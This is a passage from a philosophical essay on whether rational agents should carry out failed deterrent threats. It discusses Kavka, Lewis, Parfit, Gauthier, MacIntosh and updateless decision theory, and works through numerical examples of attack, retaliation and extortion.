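Kavka's critic James Sterba pointed out that a gunman who sincerely says "your money or your life" also hopes he won't have to shoot, yet his intention is clearly wrong. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka replies that the gunman isn't preventing any injustice. If the victim had stolen the money from him, and he needed it at once for an operation to save his child's life, forming the intention would be much less clearly wrong. This reply seems fair, but it supports only threats that prevent something about as bad as the threatened act.

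In the same book, Kavka limits the whole argument by assuming that the defender doesn't want revenge for its own sake. He needs this assumption to make the dilemma about rationality as well as morality. If she wants offenders to suffer and cares nothing about bystanders, retaliation may be an effective way to get what she wants. It would still be immoral, but she could rationally intend it and do it.

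### The toxin puzzle

A defender who does not want revenge may be unable to form the intention she needs. Kavka (1983) explains why in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, you will have the money by ten in the morning, and you are then free not to drink.

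Most people would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will already have the money or have missed it, and drinking the toxin won't change that. You will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. You can foresee this at midnight, and if you are planning to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink. Telling yourself firmly that you will drink doesn't help. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink, or having a hypnotist implant the intention.

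Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. A large reward for believing that the earth is flat would give you a reason to want the belief, but no evidence for it. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, modelled the billionaire's offer mathematically and found the same problem, because a rational player couldn't follow the best course of action.

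The defender has the same problem, with safety in place of the money and retaliation in place of drinking the toxin. She has every reason to want the intention to retaliate, but she can see that after an attack she would have conclusive reasons to hold back. Kavka describes such a person as a captive "in the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful person can form the intention easily, because she wants to punish serious offenders however much it harms others.

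The defender could try to become more like the vengeful person. Kavka compares her to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. She might put herself through re-education that would leave her caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka thinks this could be right if enough depended on it. He adds that someone who already has this flaw might be wrong to reform, because she would lose the intention that keeps attackers away. A vindictive person can therefore have a good reason not to examine her vindictiveness too closely, but only until an attack happens.

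Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, agrees that retaliation would be irrational but argues that a fully rational person can still intend it. In one example, a woman named Smith knows that a certain event would make her psychotic, with disastrous consequences for whoever caused it. This deters people who might otherwise threaten her with it, so she refuses a treatment that would cure her, which seems perfectly rational. As Kroon concedes, however, Smith does not intend her psychotic behaviour, so she isn't a good model of someone who plans to retaliate. She is a better model of someone with a violent temper, who might sensibly not try to control it even though she would regret what it made her do.

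### Judging the intention and the act separately

Kavka approves of a policy and condemns the act it calls for. David Gauthier, the main defender of carrying out failed threats, thought that anyone who accepts the policy has to accept the act as well. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, argues that Kavka's judgments are consistent, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, and one can be right while the other is wrong. The right act may unfortunately cause the wrong one, but that often happens with risky acts.

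Lewis treats the person in the same way. He thinks someone who protects his country by becoming ready to massacre people for no purpose is partly admirable and partly appalling. Lewis sees no need for a single verdict on him, unless a last judgment has to send him to heaven or hell.

He also points out that most deterrence involves no paradox. Sometimes the defender doesn't need to intend to retaliate, because she can pretend that she does, make retaliation automatic, let attackers fear that she will lose control of herself, or keep them uncertain about what she will do. Sometimes retaliation still serves a purpose after the attack, because she has staked her reputation on the threat and backing down would invite further attacks. For example, a shopkeeper may spend more on prosecuting a thief than the thief took because other thieves are watching. Deterring them gives the shopkeeper a reason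 both to intend to prosecute and to do it.

Carrying out a threat seems sensible even when it is useless, perhaps because we are used to cases where it does some good. Kavka points to criminal punishment, where failing to punish one offender makes it harder to deter the next. In his dilemma, retaliation has no such later benefits, or benefits too small to justify the harm, so we shouldn't trust a feeling we acquired where they were large.

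Lewis thought American nuclear deterrence was not paradoxical either. After a nuclear attack, the commander-in-chief wouldn't know how much of the country had survived or how many weapons the enemy still had. A counterattack might be useless, but it might also disarm the enemy or stop the war, so it could be right to launch one. Lewis thought an intention to do only what would be right was frightening enough to deter an attack.

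That defence of retaliation depends on the ruler not knowing whether hitting back would achieve anything. An idealized ruler has full information, so he would know. The ruler with the imprisoned rivals has learned from his adviser that retaliating would achieve nothing.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, supports Lewis with a case adapted from Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats are now pointless, and has reason to get away quickly, so taking the drug was rational. But before the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts achieve nothing, since the robber already knows what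 the drug does.

On Gauthier's view, as Parfit understands it, the beatings are rational because they result from a state that it was in the man's interest to be in. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. The man needed to be insane, but he didn't need to do these particular things, which were unwelcome side effects. Likewise, a deterrent policy requires the defender to be disposed to retaliate but not to actually retaliate, which she never will if the policy works.

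In Parfit's other main example, two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his dispositions from the other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even at great cost to himself, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, since there is no point in threatening someone who is known to ignore threats. But one day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut.

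The threat-ignorer knows that he will die if he refuses to give up the coconut. Parfit thinks refusing would be irrational, even if the disposition to ignore threats had saved the man's life in the past. The case is clearer still if a rescue party has just landed, because he would soon be free if he complied.

The same reasoning applies to the bomber. He may have gained a lot by becoming a threat-fulfiller, but if the other man refuses, he gains nothing by killing them both. Parfit also considers a deterrer whose threat has failed. He grants that she could expect to benefit from her policy only because she was willing to carry it out, but asks why she should "remain faithful now".

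An agent might find it easier to acquire the disposition to retaliate if she believed that carrying out failed threats was rational. But Parfit points out that a belief can be useful and still be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, the belief would be useful but still false. Idealization corrects false beliefs whether or not they are useful, so someone who relied on a useful false belief about retaliation would lose it.

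### Choosing again after the attack

Lewis and Parfit judge retaliation on the merits of the act itself. In *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), Mark Vorobej showed that retaliation can seem irrational even to someone who judges acts by the dispositions behind them. He considers a nation with the same preferences as the victim in the game.

MacIntosh's version of the argument starts from Gauthier's premise that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition to have. The best disposition is to retaliate before an attack but to hold back after one, so retaliation is irrational even by Gauthier's standard. In the game, if *d* is 0.9 and the victim counts only her own losses, then before an attack she can expect to lose 0.8 on average if she is disposed to retaliate and 6 if she isn't. After an attack, she loses 8 if she is disposed to retaliate and 6 if she isn't.

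Gauthier could reply that the agent already allowed for the chance that the threat would fail when she chose the disposition to retaliate, so she shouldn't count it again. MacIntosh answers that the circumstances have changed. When she chose, she might still have deterred the attack, and now she can't. Gauthier could also say that she should be the kind of person who sticks to her dispositions, since otherwise nobody would fear her. The same objection applies, because that may be the best kind of person to be before an attack, but afterwards it is better to be someone who reconsiders.

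Vorobej goes further than Kavka or Lewis and concludes that even the intention to retaliate is irrational. His conclusion depends on adding that it is rational to intend only what it would be rational to do, a premise Lewis denies. We can reject this premise and still accept the point about changing dispositions.

The argument assumes that the victim can change her disposition. If it is a fixed reflex, she will retaliate even though a different disposition would now be better. But MacIntosh observes that she would be acting in something like a daze, even if it was sensible to enter it. We couldn't learn from her behaviour what she would choose after thinking it through.

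### What becomes of a vindictive person

Suppose a woman has let a grudge grow because people leave her alone when they know she bears grudges, and she sees no other value in revenge. If someone attacks her anyway and she thinks clearly about what to do next, she will see that the grudge has failed to do the only thing she wanted it for. Kavka says a failed deterrer who regained full rationality after the attack would not retaliate. The ruler has had years to regain it. If he came to hate his rivals only to protect himself, he should now let the hatred go.

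The argument has much less force against someone who wants her enemies to suffer for its own sake, since retaliating would give her something she wants. Kavka, Lewis and Parfit can still tell her that the desire's past success in preventing attacks is no reason to act on it now. To show that she wouldn't retaliate, they would also have to show that reflection would weaken the desire or give her stronger reasons against acting on it.

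If attackers can foresee that she will reconsider, her threat is weaker from the start. The attacker in the game stays away only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 40 per cent. Suppose he knows she will be furious but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she will change her mind before she hits back. The chance of retaliation is then 30 per cent, and he can expect to gain 1 by attacking. If he thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that she will change her mind, the chance of retaliation is 70 per cent, and he can expect to lose 3. Her anger can therefore deter him even if it wouldn't survive long reflection, as long as he thinks she is likely to act on it first.

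Reflection weakens a threat more when the punishment is long. Suppose the attacker's loss of 10 is ten years in prison, at 1 a year. If he expects the ruler to reconsider and release him after three years, he expects to lose only 3, which is less than the 4 he gains by attacking.

### The price of clear thinking and some ways to reduce it

If these philosophers are right, clear thinkers are easier to attack. In the earlier version of the game, where a fifth of attackers would ignore any threat, a known avenger lost 1.6 per encounter and a harmless person lost 6. Someone known to think clearly before retaliating would do as badly as the harmless person.

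Kavka accepts that where deterrence dilemmas are common, the most rational people probably won't do best. But he denies that this makes retaliation rational. If a billionaire gave fortunes to everyone with some irrational trait, people would have reason to acquire the trait, but it would still be irrational. The reply is convincing as a point about what "rational" means, though it offers little comfort to someone who has been attacked.

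She can avoid part of the loss by deciding early. Kavka mentions machines that retaliate automatically and agents known to be eager to punish. If she sets up such a machine while it can still deter an attack, she never has to bring herself to intend useless harm. She does have to decide whether the protection is worth the risk that the machine will go off, and she has to put it out of her own reach, because after an attack she would have every reason to switch it off.

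A reputation can protect her too, but only if other possible attackers are watching, and the ruler has none left.

Her remaining option is to leave attackers uncertain whether she will retaliate. Kavka discusses "existential deterrence", the idea that a nation's mere ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons is enough to deter. If retaliation lowered the attacker's payoff in the game by 1,000 instead of 10, the probability of retaliation would have to be just above 0.004 to keep him away, instead of just above 0.4. A nation could therefore put off deciding whether to retaliate until an attack came, and so never form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil.

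Kavka doubts that this is safe enough for nuclear weapons, because a single failure would be catastrophic. A small chance of retaliation might not stop a reckless leader, and other countries might be slow to recognise that a leader is reckless, as the democracies were with Hitler.

The attacker also has to believe that the victim might not think clearly, or that retaliation might still achieve something she wants. She might lose her temper before she has time to think, or she might have something left after the attack that she could protect by hitting back.

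## The case that a reflective agent would carry out its threats

Kavka accepted that rational people would do badly wherever deterrence dilemmas were common, and he didn't think this counted against his view of rationality. Gauthier thought it did, because someone who wants her life to go as well as possible is reasoning in the wrong way if her reasoning makes her an easy target.

### Gauthier's argument of 1984

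Gauthier first defended carrying out failed threats in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). As MacIntosh reconstructs it, the core of the argument has three steps:

1. It is rational to do what gives the best expected result. Forming the intention to retaliate does this, so it is rational to form it.
2. An agent cannot rationally intend to do something that it would be irrational to do.
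3. The agent can rationally intend to retaliate, so retaliating must be rational too.

Kavka accepts the second step but reasons in the opposite direction. He argues that a rational victim can't form the intention to retaliate, because retaliating would be irrational. Lewis accepts forming the intention but condemns acting on it.

Gauthier rejects the obvious objection that the victim should calculate again after the attack, when retaliating would lose her 2 and gain her nothing. He argues that this counts the same risk twice. If her threat works nine times in ten, her expected loss of 0.8 is a one-in-ten chance of losing 8, and the 8 already includes the 2. She knew that the threat might fail and that she would then have to retaliate, and the plan was still much better than no plan. If she now treats the 2 as a new reason against retaliating, she is like a gambler who took a good bet, lost,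 and won't pay because paying would leave him worse off. She may reconsider only if something has happened that she didn't allow for, such as the attacker moving her children to the place she would have to shell.

Vorobej and MacIntosh answer that the attack has changed which disposition is best. They would have to say the same about the gambler if nobody can make him pay and his reputation won't suffer. Some people will accept that, but it means the objection applies to much more than revenge.

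Kroon reads Gauthier as also appealing to a person's integrity over time. The victim formed her intention rationally and nothing inside her has changed, so it seems strange that she should become irrational just by doing what she decided to do. Kroon thinks integrity also counts against the intention, because a woman who rejects useless cruelty everywhere else in her life would have to make an exception here.

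Lewis noticed another argument for Gauthier's side. Saying "I shall" is not enough to form an intention. To intend to retaliate, the victim has to give herself something that will move her to do it, presumably a desire, and retaliating will then satisfy that desire. Lewis answers in a footnote to *Devil's bargains and the real world* that retaliation would then be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would conflict with her other desires.

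### What Gauthier kept and what he gave up

Ten years later, *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence but still defended sincere assurances. Its main example comes from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in a fortnight, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help him only if she expects help in return, and she can tell when he is lying. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once she has helped him, helping her would be a pure loss to him. If he always does what is best for him from the moment of choice onward, he can't sincerely assure her that he will return the help, so he harvests alone and both are worse off.

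Gauthier concludes that the farmer should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on his life, including both the acts it leads him to choose and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. A farmer who would return the help does better than one who wouldn't, so returning it is rational.

Gauthier's view also answers Parfit's point that a belief can be useful and still be false. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how people form it, but Gauthier denies that single acts have to meet any such independent standard. An act is rational if it comes from a rational way of deliberating, and a way of deliberating is rational if it serves the person's aim. On this view, if it is useful to believe that retaliation is rational, no separate fact could make that belief false. But Parfit's examples, such as the man who dies rather than hand over a coconut, suggest that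 we judge single acts by what they will achieve.

Gauthier would drink Kavka's toxin, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He asks us to imagine that we could win the million only by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timed device set to pour the toxin into our mouths. Most people would think the money worth the discomfort. Someone who can decide to drink, and so doesn't need the device, gets the same money and a more comfortable night.

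He doesn't think every commitment binds. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise. But a buyer who offers $100 for something he could have had for $50 should still pay, as long as he would rather have it for $100 than go without it. Paying is rational even though the offer was a mistake, because nobody would deal with a buyer who paid only when he still thought he had made the best possible offer.

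Gauthier's test therefore compares two estimates: how well the person's life will go if she does the best thing her commitment allows, and how well it would have gone if she had made no commitment at all. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, she keeps it. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and she does whatever is best from now on.

A failed threat doesn't pass this test. If the victim retaliates after the attack, she ends up at −8. If she had never made the threat, the attacker would have struck and she would have held back, leaving her at −6. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because a threat, in Gauthier's sense, commits her to something worse for her than putting up with the act she wants to prevent. Carrying out a failed threat therefore leaves her worse off than if she had never made it, unless she misjudged the losses. The farmer's position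 is different, because he has to keep his word only after his neighbour has helped him, when he is already better off.

Gauthier says he changed his mind because of what the victim learns from the attack. She reasonably believed that making the threat was her best course, but the attack has shown her that it wasn't. If she retaliates because the threat was reasonable when she made it, she ignores what the attack has shown her. Someone who gives an assurance that works as intended doesn't learn that giving it was not her best course.

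The new test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose that exchanging help has a 0.8 probability of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 0.2 probability of being worth nothing, and that harvesting alone is worth 5. Exchanging help is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise to return his neighbour's help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him with 0 instead of 5, so the test doesn't require him to keep it. In Gauthier's example, his neighbour expects 8 from helping a man who will return the help only if he is lucky, and 9 from keeping to her own farm, so she doesn't help him.

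### The exception for policies

Gauthier softens this result by letting people commit to policies. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. One price war may leave the firm worse off than if it had never threatened that competitor. But if the policy has kept other prices up, the firm may still be better off than it would have been without the policy. In that case, it is rational for the firm to fight.

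Suppose the victim will meet ten would-be attackers in her life, all of whom would attack a harmless person, and her policy of retaliating deters nine. Each attack does her 6 units of harm, and retaliating does her another 2. She would suffer 60 units without the policy but suffers only 8 with it. If retaliating did her 100 units of harm instead of 2, however, a single failure of deterrence would bring her total to 106, and she would have done better without the policy. Gauthier calls threats of that kind apocalyptic, because carrying them out would bring disaster on the threatener. A rational agent can't sincerely make them, even when they would very probably work.

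| Commitment | Result of keeping it | Result of never committing | Gauthier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking the toxin | A million dollars and a day's illness | Neither | Drink |
| A single failed threat | −8 | −6 | Hold back |
| One failure under a policy that deterred nine attackers | −8 | −60 | Retaliate |
| The same failure, if retaliating loses her 100 | −106 | −60 | Hold back |

The exception is hard to defend. Suppose two women have each been attacked and will never be attacked again. One had threatened only this attacker, while the other had a policy of retaliation that protected her for years. Neither would gain by retaliating, yet on Gauthier's test the second should, because the benefits she has already received count in favour of the policy. If she should take a threat's failure into account, it is hard to see why past successes should let her ignore it. Lewis and Parfit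 would tell both women to hold back, while Gauthier in 1984 would have told both to retaliate, provided their threats had been worth making.

### Choosing a policy before the facts are in

Updateless and functional decision theory come close to Gauthier's 1984 position. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, and Yudkowsky later developed functional decision theory with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky had begun this line of work because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who knew each other well would have to betray each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The theories differ in detail but usually imply the same thing about retaliation.

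They treat a decision as the result of reasoning that other people may also be able to follow. If two calculators multiply 7 by 8, both show 56, though neither affects the other. Similarly, an attacker who knows the victim well can predict what she will do by reasoning as she would. If her reasoning leads to retaliation, he will predict retaliation. So when she decides, she should consider how his prediction would have differed if her reasoning had led to a different choice, even though he made the prediction earlier.

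That isn't enough to make her retaliate. Once he has attacked, she knows he either misread her or didn't care. To retaliate anyway, she has to choose by policy, which means following the rule that looked best before she knew whether he would attack.

In a standard example, a stranger whom you trust completely tells you that he has tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay him $100 on tails. He is very good at such predictions. The coin landed tails, and he asks for the $100. Paying gains you nothing now. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, or $4,950, in expectation, and refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays, even if she never promised to. Under Gauthier's later test, she would not have to keep a promise to pay made before the toss, because paying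 would leave her $100 worse off than if she had never made the promise.

### The game worked both ways

In the game of attack and retaliation, an agent who chooses act by act decides whether to retaliate only after she is attacked. At that point she gets −6 if she holds back and −8 if she retaliates, so she holds back, however good attackers are at predicting her. Because attackers have nothing to fear from her, she loses 6 in every encounter.

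An agent who chooses by policy compares the average results of two rules, holding back and retaliating. Retaliating is better when *p*(1 − *u*) is above 0.25, where *p* is the chance that an attacker foresees her retaliation and *u* is the share of attackers whom nothing deters. The same condition determined whether evolution would favour a rare avenger. The results below are for *u* = 0.2.

| How she chooses | Chance of an attack | What she does after one | Average result |
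|---|---|---|---|
| Act by act | 1 | Holds back | −6 |
| By policy, *p* = 0.2 | 1 | Holds back | −6 |
| By policy, *p* = 0.5 | 0.6 | Retaliates | −4.8 |
| By policy, *p* = 1 | 0.2 | Retaliates | −1.6 |

It isn't surprising that updateless reasoning agrees with evolution, since both judge a whole disposition by its average results. Unlike an avenger, who acts out of anger, the updateless agent retaliates because of her reasoning. If attackers understand how she reasons, she can think clearly and still be safe.

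The calculation assumes that attackers' predictions depend on what she would actually do. If they judge only by her facial expression, she does better as a mimic, who scowls but never retaliates. A policy of retaliation is worthwhile in this game only if it reduces the number of attacks by more than a quarter, not counting attacks deterred by a reputation she would have had anyway.

The theory supports retaliation only where a real readiness to retaliate changes what attackers expect. This is a serious limit for human beings. Attackers who know their victims can often guess how their victims will respond, but a stranger in the street judges by size, clothes and expression.

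### What an updateless avenger would do

Where the condition holds, the updateless agent punishes people who have already attacked her, even if nobody else will ever threaten her or hear of the punishment. She does this because she would have faced more attackers if she were someone who wouldn't, and she doesn't have to hate them to do it. The ruler's adviser can't change her mind by pointing out that punishment no longer makes her safer, because she never thought it did. Whether her policy should cover enemies who are already beaten depends on what would-be attackers expect to happen to them if they lose.

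She would still be more selective than a vindictive person. Someone too drunk to think about consequences can't be deterred, so if she can reliably identify such attackers, her best policy is not to retaliate against them. With *p* at 0.5, sparing them reduces her average loss from 4.8 to 4.4. She would also spare attackers who could not have known that she would retaliate, whereas a vindictive person would want them to suffer anyway.

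She complicates the earlier test in which the ruler films his rivals in cells but secretly houses them in comfort. If plotters can predict that he would fake the film, it won't frighten them, and the best policy may require real suffering. So a ruler who rejects the film doesn't necessarily value suffering for its own sake. To tell whether he does, we would also have to ask whether anyone could have predicted the trick.

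Suppose a victim has always chosen act by act, and first reads about updateless choice the day after someone attacks her. She has good reason to adopt a policy of retaliating against future attackers, because they may foresee it. That reason doesn't apply to yesterday's attacker, who predicted her response while she still chose act by act. To include him in the policy, she would have to believe that updateless choice had been the correct way to choose all along, not just that it would be useful from now on. Its usefulness doesn't show that it was correct all along, and someone who agrees with Parfit has no other reason to believe that it was.

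### The starting belief

An updateless agent judges policies by what she believed before she learned how things turned out, so her choices depend on that starting belief. With a fair coin, the case for paying is fairly clear. But if she had started out thinking that heads had only a 1 in 200 chance, the policy of paying would have been worth 50 − 99.5, or about −$50, and she would refuse. Two agents can therefore both know that the coin came up tails, agree on everything that can still happen, and act differently because they once disagreed about the odds.

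Unlike the odds of a fair coin, the odds that a threat will deter someone are often unknown. A shopkeeper may have statistics on how often the prospect of prosecution deters thieves, but a ruler who has faced a single conspiracy has no such data. One ruler might think there was a 40 per cent chance that the plotters would foresee his punishments and give up, while another might put it at 15 per cent. The threshold in the game is 25 per cent, so the first would punish them and the second would not, and it is hard to say which was wrong.

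It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. Suppose the ruler reasons from a point at which he was equally likely to become the attacker or the victim. An attack without retaliation produces a combined loss of 2, since the attacker gains 4 and the victim loses 6. With retaliation, the combined loss is 14. A policy of retaliating is then better only if it prevents more than six sevenths of attacks, or about 86 per cent. Given the same facts, the ruler might therefore retaliate if he reasons from the day he took power but not if he reasons from the earlier point.

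Defenders of updateless choice can reply that the starting belief is part of the agent's values, because it expresses how much she cares about each way the world might have gone. This reply makes the theory consistent, but it means that the ruler would be punishing his rivals partly for the sake of a world he knows is not the actual one. Someone who cared only about the actual world would have no reason to join him. Idealization is supposed to give both of them full information, but that would not settle their disagreement.

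### Races to commit

So far, only the victim has chosen a policy. If the attacker chooses one too, he can decide to attack no matter what she does. The table lists his payoff first and hers second, assuming each knows the other's policy.

| | She retaliates | She holds back |
|---|---|---|
| He attacks only if he expects no retaliation | 0, 0 | +4, −6 |
| He attacks whatever she does | −6, −8 | +4, −6 |

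If the defender has already committed to retaliating, the potential attacker does best to be careful. If he has already committed to attacking, the threat of retaliation can't deter him, and she does best to hold back. Whoever commits first gets the better outcome, but if both commit regardless of what the other does, they get the worst one.

In the commitment races problem, when an agent commits matters less than whether it does so before considering what the other will do. If the victim thinks hard about the attacker, she may discover that he has already committed himself, and then she does better to give way. She can avoid this by committing before she thinks about him, but he can do the same. Both have a reason to commit early, when they know least and are most likely to choose badly. This is a problem for the claim that reflection favours retaliation, because agents in such a race can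 gain by not reflecting.

Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents get into races to commit first, since a sane agent doesn't give in just because the other side has committed itself. Suppose he and another person have to divide $10. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they would gain nothing from the demand, no matter how early they made it. To make the demand unprofitable, Yudkowsky accepts an average of about $3.33 instead of the $4 he could have had by giving in.

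Under the same idea, the victim would retaliate less often, because retaliating slightly more than 40 per cent of the time is enough to remove the attacker's expected gain. If attackers can foresee even that, she gets the same deterrence and loses about 6.8 per attack instead of 8. With *p* at 0.5 and *u* at 0.2, her average loss falls from 4.8 to about 4.1.

Yudkowsky also rejects working out what the other side most hates and threatening to bring it about, which he calls inverting its utility function. He argues that nobody should want a world full of agents who do this. He suggested as a rule that people should destroy those who use this tactic but not use it against them in return. His version of the theory therefore gives little support to a ruler who threatens each rival with the punishment that rival dreads most.

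His reply is convincing for the division of $10, where an equal split is an obvious standard of fairness, but most conflicts have no such standard. If one side believes it deserves $6, it will see the other's refusals as an attempt to cheat it and may adopt its own policy of punishing them. Committing to attack may also be a bully's best policy if most people give way, even though he will sometimes meet someone who refuses. Her refusal keeps him from gaining by the threat, but he may still hurt her badly.

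How often this happens depends on who else is around. Where many people are stubborn, out of pride, anger or a sense of fairness, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights. An evolved readiness for revenge might then protect even people who have never heard of decision theory, by making it unwise to commit to attacking strangers.

### Retaliation and extortion

A policy of carrying out threats can serve an extortionist as well as a victim. Suppose a gangster threatens to burn down shops unless their owners pay him 3 each. A fire would cost the shopkeeper 10 and the gangster 2. Once a shopkeeper has refused, the gangster gains nothing by burning the shop, so a gangster who chooses act by act won't do it. If he chooses by policy, and his readiness to burn shops makes more than 40 per cent of shopkeepers pay, he profits overall. Under the theory, he should then burn the shops of those who refuse.

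The same reasoning may also favour refusing to pay. A shopkeeper who always pays loses 3 to every gangster. One who never pays loses 10 to each gangster who threatens him and burns his shop anyway, but nothing to those who foresee his refusal and leave him alone. Refusing is therefore better if it deters more than 70 per cent of gangsters. If all shopkeepers refused and all gangsters could foresee it, extortion would stop.

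Gauthier suspected that all threats might be irrational in a world of fully rational people, because the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting threats. But an aggressor who attacks despite his victim's threat to retaliate is also resisting a threat, just as a shopkeeper does when he refuses a gangster's demands. If it is rational for the shopkeeper to adopt a policy of resisting, we need some reason why it isn't equally rational for the aggressor.

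The best candidate for a test that separates retaliation from extortion is to compare what the person making the threat ends up with to what they would have had if the two parties had never dealt with each other. If the victim's threat works, she ends up with 0, the same as if the attacker had never existed. If the gangster's threat works, he ends up with 3, which he could not have had without the shopkeeper. On this test, a person who retaliates is protecting what she would have had anyway, while an extortionist is trying to get more. A group of agents could agree to respect the first kind of threat and resist the second, and all of them except the successful extortionists would be better off.

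It isn't always clear, though, what people would have had without each other. Gauthier describes two farms on a lane that leads to the public road. The owners have always shared the upkeep of the stretch they both use. The owner further along plans to stop contributing, because he expects his neighbour, who needs the lane anyway, to maintain it alone. The neighbour threatens to let it fall into ruin. If sharing the work is the normal state of affairs, the neighbour is defending himself against a free rider. If each owner is normally responsible only for himself, the neighbour is trying to extort labour. Gauthier sets morality and law aside and calls it a threat in either case.

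*Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein 1999) argues that the wrongfulness of an act can justify threatening a harm that it would otherwise be wrong to inflict. If the threat fails, inflicting the harm may sometimes become permissible, and one of her examples is a military commander. This restores the moral difference between the victim, who threatens to punish a wrongful attack, and the gangster, who threatens people for keeping their own money. But the difference depends on a judgment about who is in the wrong, which decision theory doesn't supply. A tyrant can say that his rivals attacked him, and they can say that his rule was extortion, backed by the threat of prison. If each side's readiness to punish would have deterred the other side enough, policy choice supports both.

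## The case that a reflective agent would come to value retaliation for its own sake

Gauthier in 1984 and the defenders of updateless choice think the victim should retaliate even though she would rather not when she considers only what retaliating will achieve. MacIntosh thinks they share a mistake with Kavka and Lewis. Both sides assume her preferences stay fixed and argue only about what she should do given them. He thinks someone in Kavka's deterrence dilemma should instead come to prefer retaliating to holding back. If her threat then fails, she will retaliate because she wants to.

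### MacIntosh's argument

MacIntosh keeps the ordinary view that it is rational to do whatever best serves the preferences one has when acting. He also agrees with Kavka that nobody can rationally intend to do what she expects to be irrational. For a defender who wants as little harm as possible, the argument then goes like this:

1. Intending to retaliate would probably prevent the attack, which is what she wants.
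2. She can't form the intention, because she knows that after an attack retaliating would only add to the harm.
3. If she preferred to retaliate after an attack, she could form the intention, and an enemy who could see this would probably stay away.
4. Acquiring the new preference therefore serves the one she has now, so it is rational to acquire it.
5. Once she has it, retaliating after an attack is what best serves her preferences, so she can rationally intend it and do it.

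In the game of attack and retaliation, the new preference reverses the agent's ranking of two outcomes. Like the intention in Kavka's dilemma, it is worth acquiring only if it would deter the attacker more than two thirds of the time. If it would deter him only half the time, it would raise the expected harm from 6 to 9.

| Her ranking | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No attack | No attack |
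| Middle | Attack, no retaliation | Attack, then retaliation |
| Worst | Attack, then retaliation | Attack, no retaliation |

The agent uses her old preferences to decide whether to adopt new ones, and then uses the new ones to decide what to do after an attack. She never acts against the preferences she has at the time, whereas Gauthier's theory required her to.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, defends the fourth step by comparing the change in desires with a doomsday machine. If it would be rational for a woman to arm a machine that retaliates automatically, it should also be rational for her to take a pill that makes her want to retaliate, provided the pill works equally well and no other device is available. The machine would retaliate without anyone choosing it at the time, whereas a woman who has taken the pill chooses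 to retaliate because doing so serves her desires.

Parfit's man who takes a drug to frighten off a robber goes on to beat his children because he loves them. The beatings are irrational because they defeat his own aims. MacIntosh's defender has no such conflict, so the man is not a counterexample. To call her irrational, Parfit would have to say that useless retaliation is not worth wanting, which is a criticism of her aim rather than of how she pursues it.

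### How a useful desire becomes an end in itself

The defender acquires her desire to retaliate for an instrumental reason, but the desire can't be instrumental, because it has to persist after her threat has failed. It can still be narrow. MacIntosh's defender goes on disliking harm in general, except for harm she had to threaten to deter an attack. The exception doesn't cover an attacker whom no threat could have influenced. A vindictive person would want that attacker to suffer too, and might be pleased to hear that he had fallen painfully ill. His illness wouldn't satisfy the defender's desire, which is to carry out her threat.

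MacIntosh thinks most people have been through a similar change. Young children, he says, start out selfish, wanting food, treats and approval. They can't hide what they want, and their parents withhold trust and approval until they see that the child cares about fairness for its own sake. This gives children a selfish reason to start caring about fairness in that way.

This is a believable account of how people acquire a desire because it benefits them and then keep it as an end in itself. Frank's theory gives anger a similar history, with natural selection in place of parents. But a child comes to care about fairness through years of praise and disapproval, not by working out that caring would benefit them. The comparison therefore shows that a useful desire can become intrinsic, but not that a rational person could acquire such a desire by reasoning alone.

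### Why she would not change back

Gauthier's defender had a disposition to retaliate, but her desires had not changed. After an attack, those desires gave her a reason to drop the disposition. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

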